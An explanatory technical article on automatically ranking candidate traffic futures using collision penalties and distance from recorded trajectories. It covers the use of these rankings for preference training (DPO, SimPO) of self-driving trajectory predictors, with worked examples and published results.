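# Ranking candidate driving futures automatically: collision rules and recorded trajectories as preference labels

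## Candidate futures, recorded futures and preference data

Self-driving software has to predict how the surrounding traffic will move over the next few seconds. It can't observe what other drivers intend, so a driving model usually outputs several continuations of the same scene, called candidate futures or modes, often with a probability for each. A scene from a driving log also has a recorded future, or ground truth, which is what the cars, cyclists and pedestrians did next. Since 2025, several research groups have used that record, together with a collision check, to rank the candidates automatically. They then train the model to make the higher-ranked candidates more likely.

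In a hypothetical example, two cars approach a junction at 10 metres per second, car A from the south and car B from the west. In the log, A drove through and B braked to a stop at the edge. A model given only the moments before this generates three candidate futures for the next three seconds. The table lists made-up but physically plausible errors, measured as the distance between a car's position in the candidate and its position in the log.

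| Candidate | What happens | Collision | Error of A after 1, 2, 3 s | Error of B after 1, 2, 3 s | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both drive through and meet in the middle | Yes | 1, 1, 1 m | 2, 7, 15 m | Last |
| 2 | A goes first, a little slowly; B waits | No | 1, 2, 3 m | 1, 1, 1 m | First |
| 3 | B goes first; A waits | No | 2, 7, 15 m | 2, 7, 15 m | Second |

A short program can produce the last column. Azevedo, Achaji and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Through Preference Optimization*, count a collision whenever two road users come within one metre of each other. They add a collision penalty to the candidate's distance from the recorded future, and the sum is a preference cost, where lower is better. The penalty is large enough to put candidates with a collision at the bottom of the ranking, so candidate 1 ranks below candidate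 3 even though it is closer to the recorded future.

### Three tasks that use such rankings

Candidate futures have three uses. The first is predicting what other road users will do. The car's planner takes these predictions as input, so a wrong one can cause needless braking or worse. The second is simulation, in which a model moves all the traffic in a virtual scene so that engineers can test driving software off the street. The third is planning, where the candidates are paths for the car itself.

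*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes prediction, simulation and planning by their aims. A predictor should be accurate and cover the different things people might do. A simulator should be realistic, meaning that its traffic shows the same spread of behaviour as real traffic. A planner should be safe and comfortable, and should make progress.

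Automatic rankings are now used in prediction, traffic simulation and planning. Azevedo and colleagues use them for prediction. In simulation, *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (Tian and Goel, 2025) ranks simulated traffic by its resemblance to the log, and *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) draws its preferences from groups of simulations that start from the same scene. In planning, DriveDPO combines similarity to human driving with rule-based safety scores, as described in the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The planner in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also gets its preference labels from rule-based scores.

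Distance from the recorded trajectory means different things in prediction and planning. If a predictor places a car 15 metres from where it went, it has made an error, or at least predicted an outcome that did not occur. A planner may end up 15 metres from where a human driver went simply because it let the other car go first.

### Why separately plausible paths collide

A marginal predictor forecasts each road user separately, while a joint predictor forecasts them together, so each of its candidates is a whole scene. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (Konstantinidis, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the standard example of a junction, where two cars predicted separately cross at the same moment, though each path looks reasonable alone.

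Suppose a marginal model gives car A a 60% chance of driving straight through and car B a 40% chance. Both figures would be right if A went first in six such meetings out of ten and B in the other four, and the two never entered together. But multiplying the separate probabilities gives a 24% chance that both go and crash, and another 24% chance that both wait, because the separate forecasts don't account for how each driver's choice depends on the other's.

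The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of road users. Six candidate paths for each of ten road users give 6<sup>10</sup> possible scenes, about 60 million. Konstantinidis and colleagues kept the search manageable by building scenes one road user at a time and extending only the most probable combinations.

Marginal predictors remain attractive because they are simpler to build and, as Azevedo and colleagues note, generally more accurate for each road user taken singly. In *MotionLM*, Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) counted 71 entries for marginal prediction and 14 for the joint task on one of Waymo's public leaderboards, but they judged marginal predictions insufficient as input to a planner. Their joint model works much like a language model. Every half second it picks one of 169 small movements for each road user, based on what all of them did in the previous steps,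 so B can brake because A has already moved. Newer competitions, including those of the Argoverse 2 and Waymo datasets, now also set joint tasks, according to *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

### Measuring distance from the record

The two main measures are average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the candidate and the recorded future over all time steps, and final displacement error (FDE), the distance at the last step. For car B in candidate 1, the errors are 2, 7 and 15 metres, so its ADE is 8 metres and its FDE is 15 metres. Averaged over both cars, the three candidates have ADEs of 4.5, 1.5 and 8 metres and FDEs of 8, 2 and 15 metres.

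A model offers several candidates but only one future happened, so benchmarks usually report only the best candidate's error. They can choose that candidate in two ways, which give different scores. The marginal version picks the best candidate for each road user separately and then averages the errors. Suppose car A does best in candidate 1 and car B in candidate 2, each with an FDE of 1 metre. The marginal score is 1 metre, even though the model never proposed a scene containing both of those trajectories. The joint version first averages the cars' errors within each candidate and then picks the candidate with the lowest average, which here is candidate 2, at 2 metres.

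Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Metrics Matter*, call this mixing and matching. They found that, on recordings of pedestrians with 20 candidates per scene, the joint errors were often twice the marginal errors that papers had been reporting. Weng and colleagues call the joint errors JADE and JFDE, Konstantinidis and colleagues use minSADE and minSFDE, and Azevedo and colleagues use MinJointFDE.

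Even the joint minimum is forgiving in one respect. It would be 2 metres for this model whatever candidate 1 contained, crash included.

### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop test compares one prediction or plan with a recorded scene, in which all other road users move exactly as they did in the log. In a closed-loop test, the car carries out the start of its plan, the simulator updates the scene, and the model plans again from the car's new position.

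*DriveE2E* (2025) bases its definitions on who controls the other road users and whether the car's view comes from the log or the simulator. Its benchmark mixes log and simulation, since the other cars replay the log while the tested car sees newly generated images. Replayed cars never give way to a car that was not there when they were recorded, so, as Montali and colleagues point out, they seem far more aggressive than real drivers. Cars that follow simple reactive rules, by contrast, yield too readily.

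The choice of test can change how well a model appears to drive. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that mainly scores a four-second plan made from one logged moment, four leading models planned 86 to 95% of the turns successfully under a strict rule. In three closed-loop simulators, under a more lenient rule, those four and two others passed 36% of turns on average, while replays of the recorded human drives passed 88 to 100%. Rendering artefacts did not explain the failures. When a model passed a turn from one start but failed it from another, the car in the failed run usually let a small heading error grow inside the junction. A model tested on logs of competent driving never faces that situation.

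### What imitation leaves out

Driving models first learn by imitation. Developers give the model a logged scene, compare its output with what the human driver or the surrounding traffic did, and adjust the model to reduce the difference. Yang and colleagues write this objective as minimising the average discrepancy between the model's output and the expert's, with no term for collisions.

A model that copied recorded driving perfectly would hardly need a collision rule, since logs contain few crashes. Real copies are imperfect, though, and the objective measures only the size of an error, not its direction. If car B stops one metre short of its recorded position, or one metre past it and in car A's path, the error is one metre either way. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in real plans for 151 difficult scenes, where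 deviations of similar size could be harmless or could create a severe risk of collision. Of the three planners they compared, the one with the lowest average displacement error (ADE) introduced a new danger in 65% of scenes, and the one with the highest did so in 51%. Their ADEs were close (2.44 and 2.62 metres), and within a single planner's output, larger errors did go with more danger. Distance from the record is therefore informative, but it is a poor basis for choosing between planners that all stay fairly close to it.

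Many predictors are trained with a winner-takes-all rule, which corrects only the candidate nearest the recorded future. The other candidates get no feedback, and Konstantinidis and colleagues show a scene in which one of them has both cars suddenly driving backwards. In their comparison, the model closest to the record had a lower joint final displacement error (FDE) than recombined marginal predictions, at 2.01 metres against 2.46, but a higher collision rate, at 1.5% against 0.9%.

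Models that work like language models learn by maximising the probability of the recorded movements. This objective penalises a model severely for ruling out a movement a driver made, but only mildly for giving a little probability to movements no driver made. Tian and Goel attribute part of their model's unrealistic behaviour to this imbalance.

One remedy is to penalize collisions in the training objective. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention and Trajectory* (2026) trains its lane-change predictor with a penalty whenever two predicted vehicles come closer than a set distance. Preference training instead leaves the imitation stage unchanged and adds a second stage after it.

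### Preference data and the cost of human labels

Preference data consists of comparisons between outputs for the same input. Each comparison is either a pair with the better output marked or a longer list ranked from best to worst. Using preference data came into driving from language models, which have a similar problem because predicting the next word of existing text does not by itself produce the answers people want.

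Developers therefore had people compare pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict those choices and adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Newer direct methods skip the second model and raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Comparing two pieces of text is fairly cheap. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that trains scoring models, annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, which cost an estimated 10 to 70 US cents. Traffic is harder to judge because the flaw may lie with any road user at any moment. Tian and Goel timed five people as they ranked 500 pairs of simulated scenes by realism. A comparison took 0.7 seconds on average with one road user, 9.8 seconds with 20 and 42.1 seconds with 80. Scenes in the simulation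 challenge they worked on contain up to 128 road users.

Tian and Goel estimated that one annotator would need 633 days to make all the comparisons in their experiments. They used 16 comparisons per training scene, and the Waymo training set has 486,995 scenes. If they used all of them, 633 days allows about seven seconds per comparison, working around the clock, so the real annotation time would be considerably longer.

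Careful ratings take even longer. For *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025), a Waymo dataset of rare driving situations, trained raters find the critical moment in a 20-second clip and choose three paths from a small set of machine-generated options. They score each path from 0 to 10 on safety, legality, reaction time, unnecessary braking and efficiency. Waymo released such ratings for 479 clips. For *WorldLens* (2025), ten annotators scored generated driving videos, taking about two minutes per annotation and over 930 hours in total. This much work is practical for a test set, especially when raters judge only one car's path, but rating a training set with millions of comparisons this way would be much harder.

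Azevedo and colleagues argue that driving predictions don't need human raters, because a program can detect the bad ones, which they define as those that collide or stray too far from the recorded trajectory. The argument is stronger for collisions than for distance, because a program can check whether two predicted cars overlap from the candidate alone, while the recording shows only one of several acceptable outcomes. Xu and colleagues stress this limitation of average displacement error (ADE).

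Each check is also a proxy for safe or realistic driving, and a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). For example, Montali and colleagues point out that a model can reach a collision rate of zero by keeping every car still.

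## Scoring a future by its distance from the record and by collisions

The preference cost that Azevedo and colleagues, at the carmaker Stellantis and the École des Mines in Paris, compute for each candidate future has two terms:

C = avgFDE + λR

The first term, avgFDE, is the final displacement error (FDE) in metres, averaged over all road users in the candidate. R is a penalty for road users who come too close to each other, and λ is a fixed weight, set to 1,000 in the main experiments.

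### The repeller cost

R is the "repeller" cost from *MotionDiffuser* (Jiang, Cornman and colleagues, 2023). It depends on the distance d between every pair of road users at every time step. A pair closer than a chosen radius r contributes 1 − d/r, which rises from 0 at the radius to 1 when the two positions coincide. Pairs further apart contribute nothing. R is the mean of the positive contributions, so it lies between 0 and 1.

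Jiang and colleagues, at Waymo, designed the repeller to steer a model while it generates trajectories, not to rank them afterwards. Their predictor refines random noise step by step into a traffic scene, and the slope of the repeller cost pushes nearby road users apart as it does so. A repeller with a radius of 5 metres cut the rate of overlaps between predicted road users from 5.9% to 0.8%, but raised the joint average displacement error (ADE) of the best candidate from 1.26 to 1.36 metres.

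Azevedo and colleagues give no value for r, but the choice affects how ordinary traffic is scored. Two cars driving side by side in neighbouring lanes have centres roughly 3.5 metres apart. With a radius of 5 metres, they would contribute 0.3 at every step, which adds 300 to the cost.

### A worked ranking

Suppose that r is 2 metres and that a model has produced three futures for a scene with two cars.

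| Future | Average final error | Closest approach | R | Cost | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 m | Never within 2 m | 0 | 3.0 | First |
| B | 1.0 m | 0.5 m, for one step | 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75 | 751 | Last |
| C | 1.2 m | 1.9 m, for one step | 1 − 1.9/2 = 0.05 | 51.2 | Second |

Future B is closest to the record and comes last, as intended. The order of A and C is more debatable, because C ends much nearer the record than A and has no collision under the paper's 1-metre test. C ranks below A because its cars were 10 centimetres inside the radius for one time step.

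With these settings, each centimetre inside the radius costs as much as 5 metres of average final error. For comparison, the best candidates of the models that Azevedo and colleagues started from missed the record by 0.6 to 4.2 metres on average, depending on the model and dataset. Almost any close approach therefore outweighs any realistic deviation, and distance from the record mostly decides the order among candidates in which everyone keeps clear. (The effect on the trained model is smaller than this suggests, since training with λ = 0 reduced collisions by a similar amount.)

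### How averaging can reward a second near miss

Because R is a mean, an additional mistake can lower it. Suppose the cars in future B spend ten more steps at 1.9 metres, besides their one step at 0.5 metres. Each new step contributes only 0.05, so R falls from 0.75 to (0.75 + 10 × 0.05) / 11, or about 0.11. The cost drops from 751 to about 115, even though the future is worse.

That can put a collision ahead of a near miss. In a fourth future, with the same average error as B, the cars come within 1.5 metres of each other for one step. Its R is 0.25 and its cost is 251. The longer version of B now ranks above this future, even though only B has a collision by the 1-metre test. Extra pairs have the same effect as extra steps. If two other cars elsewhere in the scene pass at 1.9 metres for one step, the R of the original future B falls from 0.75 to 0.40.

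Azevedo and colleagues write that a high λ guarantees that candidates with collisions move down the ranking. These candidates do fall below those in which nobody enters the radius, but they can still rank above some in which cars enter it without colliding. This is most likely when cars drift together slowly, as in a bad merge, because they then spend many steps just inside the radius. It matters less for steering, the repeller's original purpose, because the slope of the mean still pushes every close pair apart.

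An easy fix is to divide by a number that is the same for every candidate. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention and Trajectory* trains its lane-change predictor with a penalty of this kind. Each pair closer than 2 metres adds its shortfall in metres, and the total is divided by the number of all pairs and time steps, close or not. Over that model's 40-step forecast, the penalty would be 0.038 for the original future B and 0.063 for the longer version, because the extra near misses increase the total but not the divisor.

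### Vehicle size, braking, fault and roads

Both terms of the cost treat a road user as a point. A typical car is about 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, so two cars, one behind the other, can overlap by 3 metres and still pass the 1-metre test. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) raises the threshold to 1.5 metres, on the grounds that two narrow cars would touch if the centrelines of their paths were any closer. This threshold accounts for the cars' width but not their length.

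A better check needs the shape of each vehicle. The INTERACTION dataset's collision check, which *FJMP* (2022) uses to find interacting road users, represents each vehicle as several circles. It reports a collision when the centres of any two circles from different vehicles are closer than the sum of the vehicles' widths divided by √3.8. For two cars 1.8 metres wide, the threshold is about 1.85 metres.

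The distance term, like the imitation objective, ignores the direction of an error. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with emergency braking. A plan that runs ahead of the human driver's trajectory may hit the car in front, while one that lags behind the trajectory tends to be safe.

The collision term may fail to make up for this. Suppose a driver in the log stopped 2 metres behind a stationary car, with the two cars' centres 6.5 metres apart. In one candidate, the driver brakes too late and stops 3 metres further on, with the front of the car a metre inside the other. In another, the driver brakes too early and stops 3 metres short of the logged position. If the stationary car is predicted perfectly, the final error averaged over the two cars is 1.5 metres in both candidates. The centres in the crash are still 3.5 metres apart, outside a 2-metre collision radius,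 so the collision term adds nothing and both candidates score 1.5.

A larger radius would detect this crash, but it would also penalise the two cars driving side by side, whose centres are the same 3.5 metres apart. No value of r can distinguish these cases without information about size and heading.

FDE also measures error only at the last time step. A car that brakes a second later than the recorded one, and much harder, has an FDE of zero if it stops in the same place. However, in their study of difficult scenes, Sun and colleagues found that FDE and the average error over five seconds tracked new dangers better than the average error over three seconds. Many failures became visible only after a car had, for example, entered the path of other traffic or ended up in the wrong lane.

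The cost also doesn't distinguish between the car that causes a collision and the car that suffers one, since a close pair contributes the same amount either way. This is reasonable for a predictor, because a crash is unlikely whoever is to blame. But a planner that gets hit from behind while waiting at a red light should rank above one that drives into the car ahead. Software can at least record how the vehicles collided. The *l5kit.evaluation.metrics module*, part of Woven Planet's toolkit for driving research, uses each vehicle's position, size and heading to classify a collision as front, rear or side, according to which edge of the tested car has the longest overlap with the other vehicle.

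Finally, the cost does not use a map, so a candidate that leaves a car on the pavement 1 metre from its recorded position ranks above one that leaves it in its lane but 2 metres behind that position. The cost does not include traffic lights either, except to the extent that the recorded drivers obeyed them.

A separate rule against leaving the road would close part of this gap, but it would sometimes conflict with the record. In 483 test samples from *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the recorded car never collided with anything, but it complied with the map for the first three seconds in only 91.5% of samples. Xu and colleagues point out that a car may have good reason to go partly off the road in an emergency.

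### One recording as the standard

Even with a perfect collision check, the cost would still include the distance from a single recording. In the previous section's junction example, the candidate in which the car from the west goes first and the other waits is safe, but its average final error is 15 metres. A candidate in which both cars ended up in a field, 14 metres from their recorded final positions, would rank above it as long as they didn't collide.

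How serious this is depends on the task. For prediction, the recorded outcome is at least a sample of what drivers do. If the car from the south goes first in six of ten similar meetings, that outcome will be the preferred one in six labels and the alternative in four, so over many scenes the labels should roughly reflect how common each outcome is. That doesn't help with planning, where the less common manoeuvre may be just as good.

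The problem is also smaller where road users interact little, as on highways. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes a way to evaluate predictors, argues that simple error measures are often sufficient there. But Azevedo and colleagues deliberately select scenes with more interaction. They keep about 15% of the training data, made up of scenes where predicted road users come within 1 metre of each other and scenes where the highest and lowest costs differ by more than a threshold (2.5 for the Argoverse 2 dataset). The threshold is sensible because the order of candidates with nearly equal costs is close to arbitrary. However, a junction where either car could have gone first is the kind of scene that passes this filter.

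Sometimes the recording shows bad driving. *INTERACTION Dataset* (2019) describes one of the three datasets that Azevedo and colleagues use, and reports several near-collisions and one slight collision. In one near-collision, a driver with the right of way had to swerve to avoid a car turning left from a stop sign. In the collision, a driver turning right from a stop sign may have expected the other car to go straight, but it was also turning right, into a different road. A prediction that matched this collision exactly would have a final error of zero, but the collision term could still rank it last.

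*SSL-Interactions* (2024) avoids this conflict in its evaluation by counting a predicted near-collision only if the same road users kept their distance in the recording. This condition would also help with pedestrians walking side by side, whom a plain 1-metre test would treat as colliding.

Another way to loosen the standard is to compare a candidate with several acceptable futures, as Xu and colleagues do with the three rated paths they collected for each scene. A plan gets a path's full rating if it stays inside a box around that path. Outside the box, it gets a rapidly shrinking share of the rating, with a minimum score of 4. At each checkpoint, the plan receives the best score that any of the three paths gives it. At normal road speeds, the box three seconds ahead allows an error of 4 metres along the path but only 1 metre to the side. Being slightly early or late therefore lowers the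 score less than being in the wrong part of the road, but running ahead and lagging behind are penalized equally.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested a similar score on simulated drives. They labelled several reference paths for each scene, including good driving and crashes, and compared the resulting scores with the car's closed-loop performance. The correlation was 0.59, against −0.45 for distance from a single expert path (negative because larger errors went with worse driving). The extra references helped, but the score still explained only about 35% of the variance in performance, compared with about 20% for the single-path distance.

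The extra references also take human work. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* has at least three annotated manoeuvres for each test scene. Doing the same for training data would require much of the labelling that automatic rankings are supposed to avoid.

### Only the order matters

Azevedo and colleagues have a reasonable reply to some of these objections. Their training method uses only the order of the candidates, so it doesn't matter whether a near-crash scores 751 or 7,510. The size of the score matters only when they select scenes. A crude formula can therefore still be useful if it usually ranks bad candidates below good ones, and in the worked example it ranks the near-crash last.

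This reply does not help where the order itself is wrong, as with the longer version of future B, or where a crash and an early stop tie. Using only the order also hides near-ties. The scene filter compares the highest cost with the lowest, so a selected scene may still contain two harmless candidates whose errors differ by 10 centimetres, and the program has to rank one above the other.

Their second reply is that any method that ranks the candidates can replace the cost, including one that doesn't use the recorded future. The same procedure would work with a better collision check, a fixed denominator, or a different measure of distance, such as the one Tian and Goel compute over driving features instead of raw positions.

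*Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) replaces the weighted sum with strict priorities. It ranks paths by a safety score, breaks ties by how close the paths end to a target, and breaks any remaining ties by length. In a small survey based on bird's-eye views of traffic, this ranking matched 124 of 146 votes (84.9%). Ranking by safety alone matched 72.9%, and ranking by distance to the target alone matched 56.2%.

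We can apply the same idea to the worked example by ranking futures on the 1-metre collision test first and distance from the record second. The order changes from A, C, B to C, A, B, and ten extra steps at 1.9 metres no longer improve B's position. However, C may not deserve first place. The centres of its two cars are 1.9 metres apart, which leaves a gap of about 10 centimetres if the cars are side by side. If one is behind the other, they have already crashed.

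## Training a trajectory predictor on automatic rankings

After a program ranks the candidate futures, Azevedo and colleagues use the ranking to adjust a predictor that has finished its ordinary training. The adjustment directly affects the probabilities the model assigns to its candidates, and only indirectly affects the trajectories.

### Building and ranking the scenes

A marginal predictor gives each road user a separate list of scored trajectories. Azevedo and colleagues sort each list by score and group trajectories of the same rank, so the first candidate scene contains everyone's most likely trajectory, the second contains everyone's second most likely, and so on. Six trajectories per road user therefore give six scenes, however many road users there are. The average of the raw scores in a scene determines its probability.

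This pairing takes little computation but is crude. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026), which predicts whole scenes directly, argues that scores for single road users do not reliably rank scenes. Preference training is in effect an attempt to correct that ranking.

Suppose two cars at a junction each have two predicted trajectories, going and waiting. The model gives car A a 60% chance of going and car B a 55% chance. The first candidate combines each car's higher-scoring trajectory, so both cars go and crash, and the second combines the lower-scoring ones, so both wait. The program ranks the second candidate above the first, and training raises the scores of both waiting trajectories. B's chance of going soon drops below 50%, while A's is still above it. The first candidate now has A going and B waiting, and the second has the reverse. Neither contains a collision, although the trajectories themselves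 are unchanged.

The program must rank new pairs of candidates as the model changes. Language-model developers can avoid this because a language model can compute the probability of any text, including text that annotators labelled months ago. According to Azevedo and colleagues, trajectory predictors generally cannot compute the probability of a stored future and can only score the candidates they have just produced.

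Training uses only the roughly 15% of scenes that pass the previous section's filter. The threshold for the difference between the highest and lowest costs is 2.5 on Argoverse 2 and 1.0 on INTERACTION, which is an easier dataset. Because the collision term has a weight of 1,000, a difference of 0.0025 in the repeller cost becomes 2.5 after weighting. Almost any Argoverse 2 scene in which one candidate contains a close approach and another doesn't will therefore pass.

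### Turning a ranking into a training objective

To learn from a ranking, the model needs a formula that connects preferences to numbers. The usual choice for pairs is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives every option a hidden reward r, and the probability that option a beats option b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

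Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the loss, −ln P, where P is the probability the formula gives to a preference in the data. The loss is close to zero when P is near 1 and large when P is near 0.

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to full rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. First the best option wins against all the others, then the second best wins against those that remain, and so on. For three options in the order a, b, c:

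P(a, b, c) = e<sup>r(a)</sup> / (e<sup>r(a)</sup> + e<sup>r(b)</sup> + e<sup>r(c)</sup>) × e<sup>r(b)</sup> / (e<sup>r(b)</sup> + e<sup>r(c)</sup>)

Azevedo and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, so each scene contributes its whole ranking and not just one pair. With only two options, this model is the same as the Bradley–Terry model.

### DPO and the reference model

The formulas don't specify where the rewards come from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model estimates them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can do without this second model. Their method, known as DPO, starts from the same goal as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model before preference training. A constant β sets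 the price of drifting. The best possible model under this goal has a known form:

π(y) = π<sub>ref</sub>(y) × e<sup>r(y)/β</sup> / Z

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to output y, π<sub>ref</sub>(y) is the reference model's probability, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y)) + β ln Z

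Z is hard to compute, but it is the same for every output to a given input, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. With w for the preferred output and l for the rejected one, the loss is:

L<sub>DPO</sub> = −ln σ(β ln(π(w) / π<sub>ref</sub>(w)) − β ln(π(l) / π<sub>ref</sub>(l)))

Everything in this formula is a probability that one of the two models can compute. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty for drifting keeps the model near outputs on which the reward is accurate. It also helps prevent the model from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

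*VL-DPO* (2026) applies DPO to a driving predictor. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, picks one of twelve trajectories for each scene. The loss compares that trajectory with each of the other eleven, using a frozen copy of the predictor as the reference.

### SimPO and the margin

DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference model, so it can leave a pair of candidates in the wrong order. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred candidate a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.4, and training changes these to 0.2 and 0.3. The preferred candidate's probability has doubled and the rejected one's has fallen by a quarter, so DPO gives the preferred candidate the higher reward even though it is still less likely. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that DPO left about half of its training pairs in the wrong order by average log-probability.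 Such misordering would be a particular problem for a predictor whose scores decide how road users are paired.

SimPO removes the reference model and uses the log-probability itself as the reward. For text, Meng and colleagues divide it by the length of the answer, because longer texts have lower probabilities. Azevedo and colleagues leave this out, since all their futures have the same length and the model gives each one a single probability. For a pair, their loss is:

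L = −ln σ(β ln π(w) − β ln π(l) − γ)

The constant γ is a target margin, the minimum amount by which the preferred candidate's reward should exceed the rejected candidate's.

If a preferred candidate has probability 0.3 and a rejected one has 0.2, and β is 2, the value Azevedo and colleagues use, the difference in reward is 2 ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.81. Without a margin, the loss is 0.37, which is fairly low because the order is already right. With a margin of γ = 5, the difference falls 4.19 short of the margin and the loss is 4.20. The strength of the push to separate the two candidates rises from 0.31 to 0.985, out of a maximum of 1. The margin is met only when the preferred candidate is e<sup>γ/β</sup> = e<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 12, times as likely as the rejected one. The push has only fallen to half strength when the gap in log-probability reaches γ/β, and it fades gradually beyond that,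 although *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a study of language models, describes it as persisting until the gap reaches that value.

In a full ranking, the margin grows with the distance between two positions. The target ratio of probabilities is 12 for neighbours, about 150 for first and third, and about 270,000 for first and sixth. A model that met all these targets exactly would give its top candidate 92% of the probability and the second 7.5% in every scene. The margin doesn't depend on the size of the difference in cost, so a near-tie between two harmless candidates gets the same factor of 12 as a safe future ranked just above a crash. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out that the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that one option is preferred, but not the extent of the preference.

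The margin can also distort probabilities that were right. In the earlier junction example, car A goes first in six of ten similar meetings, so the labels split 60 to 40. If the model has just two candidates, one for each order, then with β = 2 and no margin the loss is lowest when the model gives "A first" a probability of 55%. With γ = 5, that probability rises to about 90%. A planner that relied on this figure would put the chance that B goes first at about 10% instead of 40%.

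When the labels are not split, there is no such balance. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes another preference loss, cites a result by Azar and colleagues that DPO overfits when preferences are deterministic, because the implied reward grows towards infinity and the reference model no longer restrains the model being trained. A program that always ranks a crash below a safe future produces deterministic preferences. This may be harmless for crashes, since their probability should be close to zero, but it is less desirable when the labels reflect only small differences in distance.

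### Measuring collisions and accuracy

Azevedo and colleagues report two collision measures for the six most probable candidates of each scene. The scene collision rate (SCR) is the share of candidates that contain a collision by the 1-metre test. The probability-weighted version (pSCR) sums the probabilities of those candidates. If two of six candidates contain a collision, with probabilities of 5% and 10%, SCR is 33% and pSCR is 15%. The accuracy measure is the joint final displacement error (FDE) of the best candidate.

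Azevedo and colleagues trained four predictors for five passes through the filtered scenes. QCNet is a marginal model that starts each forecast from a set of learned anchors, which helps it cover different manoeuvres. BeTop is a joint model that first predicts how the road users' paths will interact. The other two are versions of FJMP, which predicts which road users will influence which others, then forecasts the influencers first and the rest in response to them. FJMP-Joint uses this full method, while FJMP-Marginal omits the influence graph. Azevedo and colleagues added scores to both versions. The table gives collisions per thousand candidates.

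| Model | Dataset | SCR | pSCR | Joint final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | Argoverse 2 | 8.64 → 6.29 (−27%) | 2.86 → 1.23 (−57%) | 1.366 → 1.375 m (+1%) |
| FJMP-Marginal | Argoverse 2 | 28.43 → 26.52 (−7%) | 25.43 → 14.29 (−44%) | 2.128 → 2.199 m (+3%) |
| FJMP-Joint | Argoverse 2 | 25.34 → 25.20 (−0.5%) | 29.40 → 27.83 (−5%) | 2.013 → 2.020 m (+0.3%) |
| BeTop | Waymo | 12.81 → 8.14 (−36%) | 11.55 → 7.24 (−37%) | 4.153 → 4.453 m (+7%) |
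| FJMP-Marginal | INTERACTION | 0.16 → 0.14 (−9%) | 0.10 → 0.09 (−7%) | 0.616 → 0.617 m (+0.2%) |
| FJMP-Joint | INTERACTION | 0.10 → 0.08 (−14%) | 0.10 → 0.09 (−3%) | 0.633 → 0.745 m (+17%) |

The percentages are from the paper, except for the increase in FJMP-Marginal's error on Argoverse 2. The paper gives this as +9%, but an increase from 2.128 to 2.199 metres is about 3%.

Collisions became rarer and accuracy worsened in every row. This looks like a good tradeoff for QCNet, whose error grew by less than a centimetre. BeTop's error grew by 30 centimetres, although its forecasts extend further, to eight seconds. On INTERACTION, FJMP-Joint's error grew by 11 centimetres while its collisions fell by about two per 100,000 candidates, which is hard to justify. Collisions were so rare there that the percentages mean little.

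Dividing pSCR by SCR shows whether training made colliding candidates less probable or only less common. For QCNet, colliding candidates became less common, and their average probability fell from 5.5% to 3.3%. For BeTop, they became a third less common, but the ratio of pSCR to SCR hardly changed (0.90 before and 0.89 after), so those that remained were about as probable as before. This is surprising because the loss acts on probabilities and should affect pSCR most.

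QCNet's pSCR may have fallen because the model learned to recognise colliding candidates, or because it became more confident in general. The margin pushes probability towards the top candidate, and if that candidate is usually safe, all the others lose probability whether or not they contain collisions. The published figures don't separate these effects. Comparing predicted probabilities with how often each outcome occurred would help, since none of the three reported measures would reveal overconfidence.

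### Mode collapse and oversampling

The results for FJMP were weak partly because its candidates were too similar (mode collapse). If all six candidate trajectories for a car go straight through the junction at nearly the same speed, the car waits in none of the possible pairings. Azevedo and colleagues report that both versions of FJMP had severe mode collapse, and they consider models with anchors, such as QCNet and BeTop, more promising. FJMP-Marginal did better where road users interact. On the Argoverse 2 validation scenes that pass the filter, its SCR fell by 29% and its pSCR by 56%.

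Mode collapse also occurs in predictors other than FJMP. *Mode Collapse Happens* measures it as the share of moments at which a predictor leaves out a feasible outcome of an encounter between two road users. In one example scene, the predictor did so in 9 of 11 frames (81.8%).

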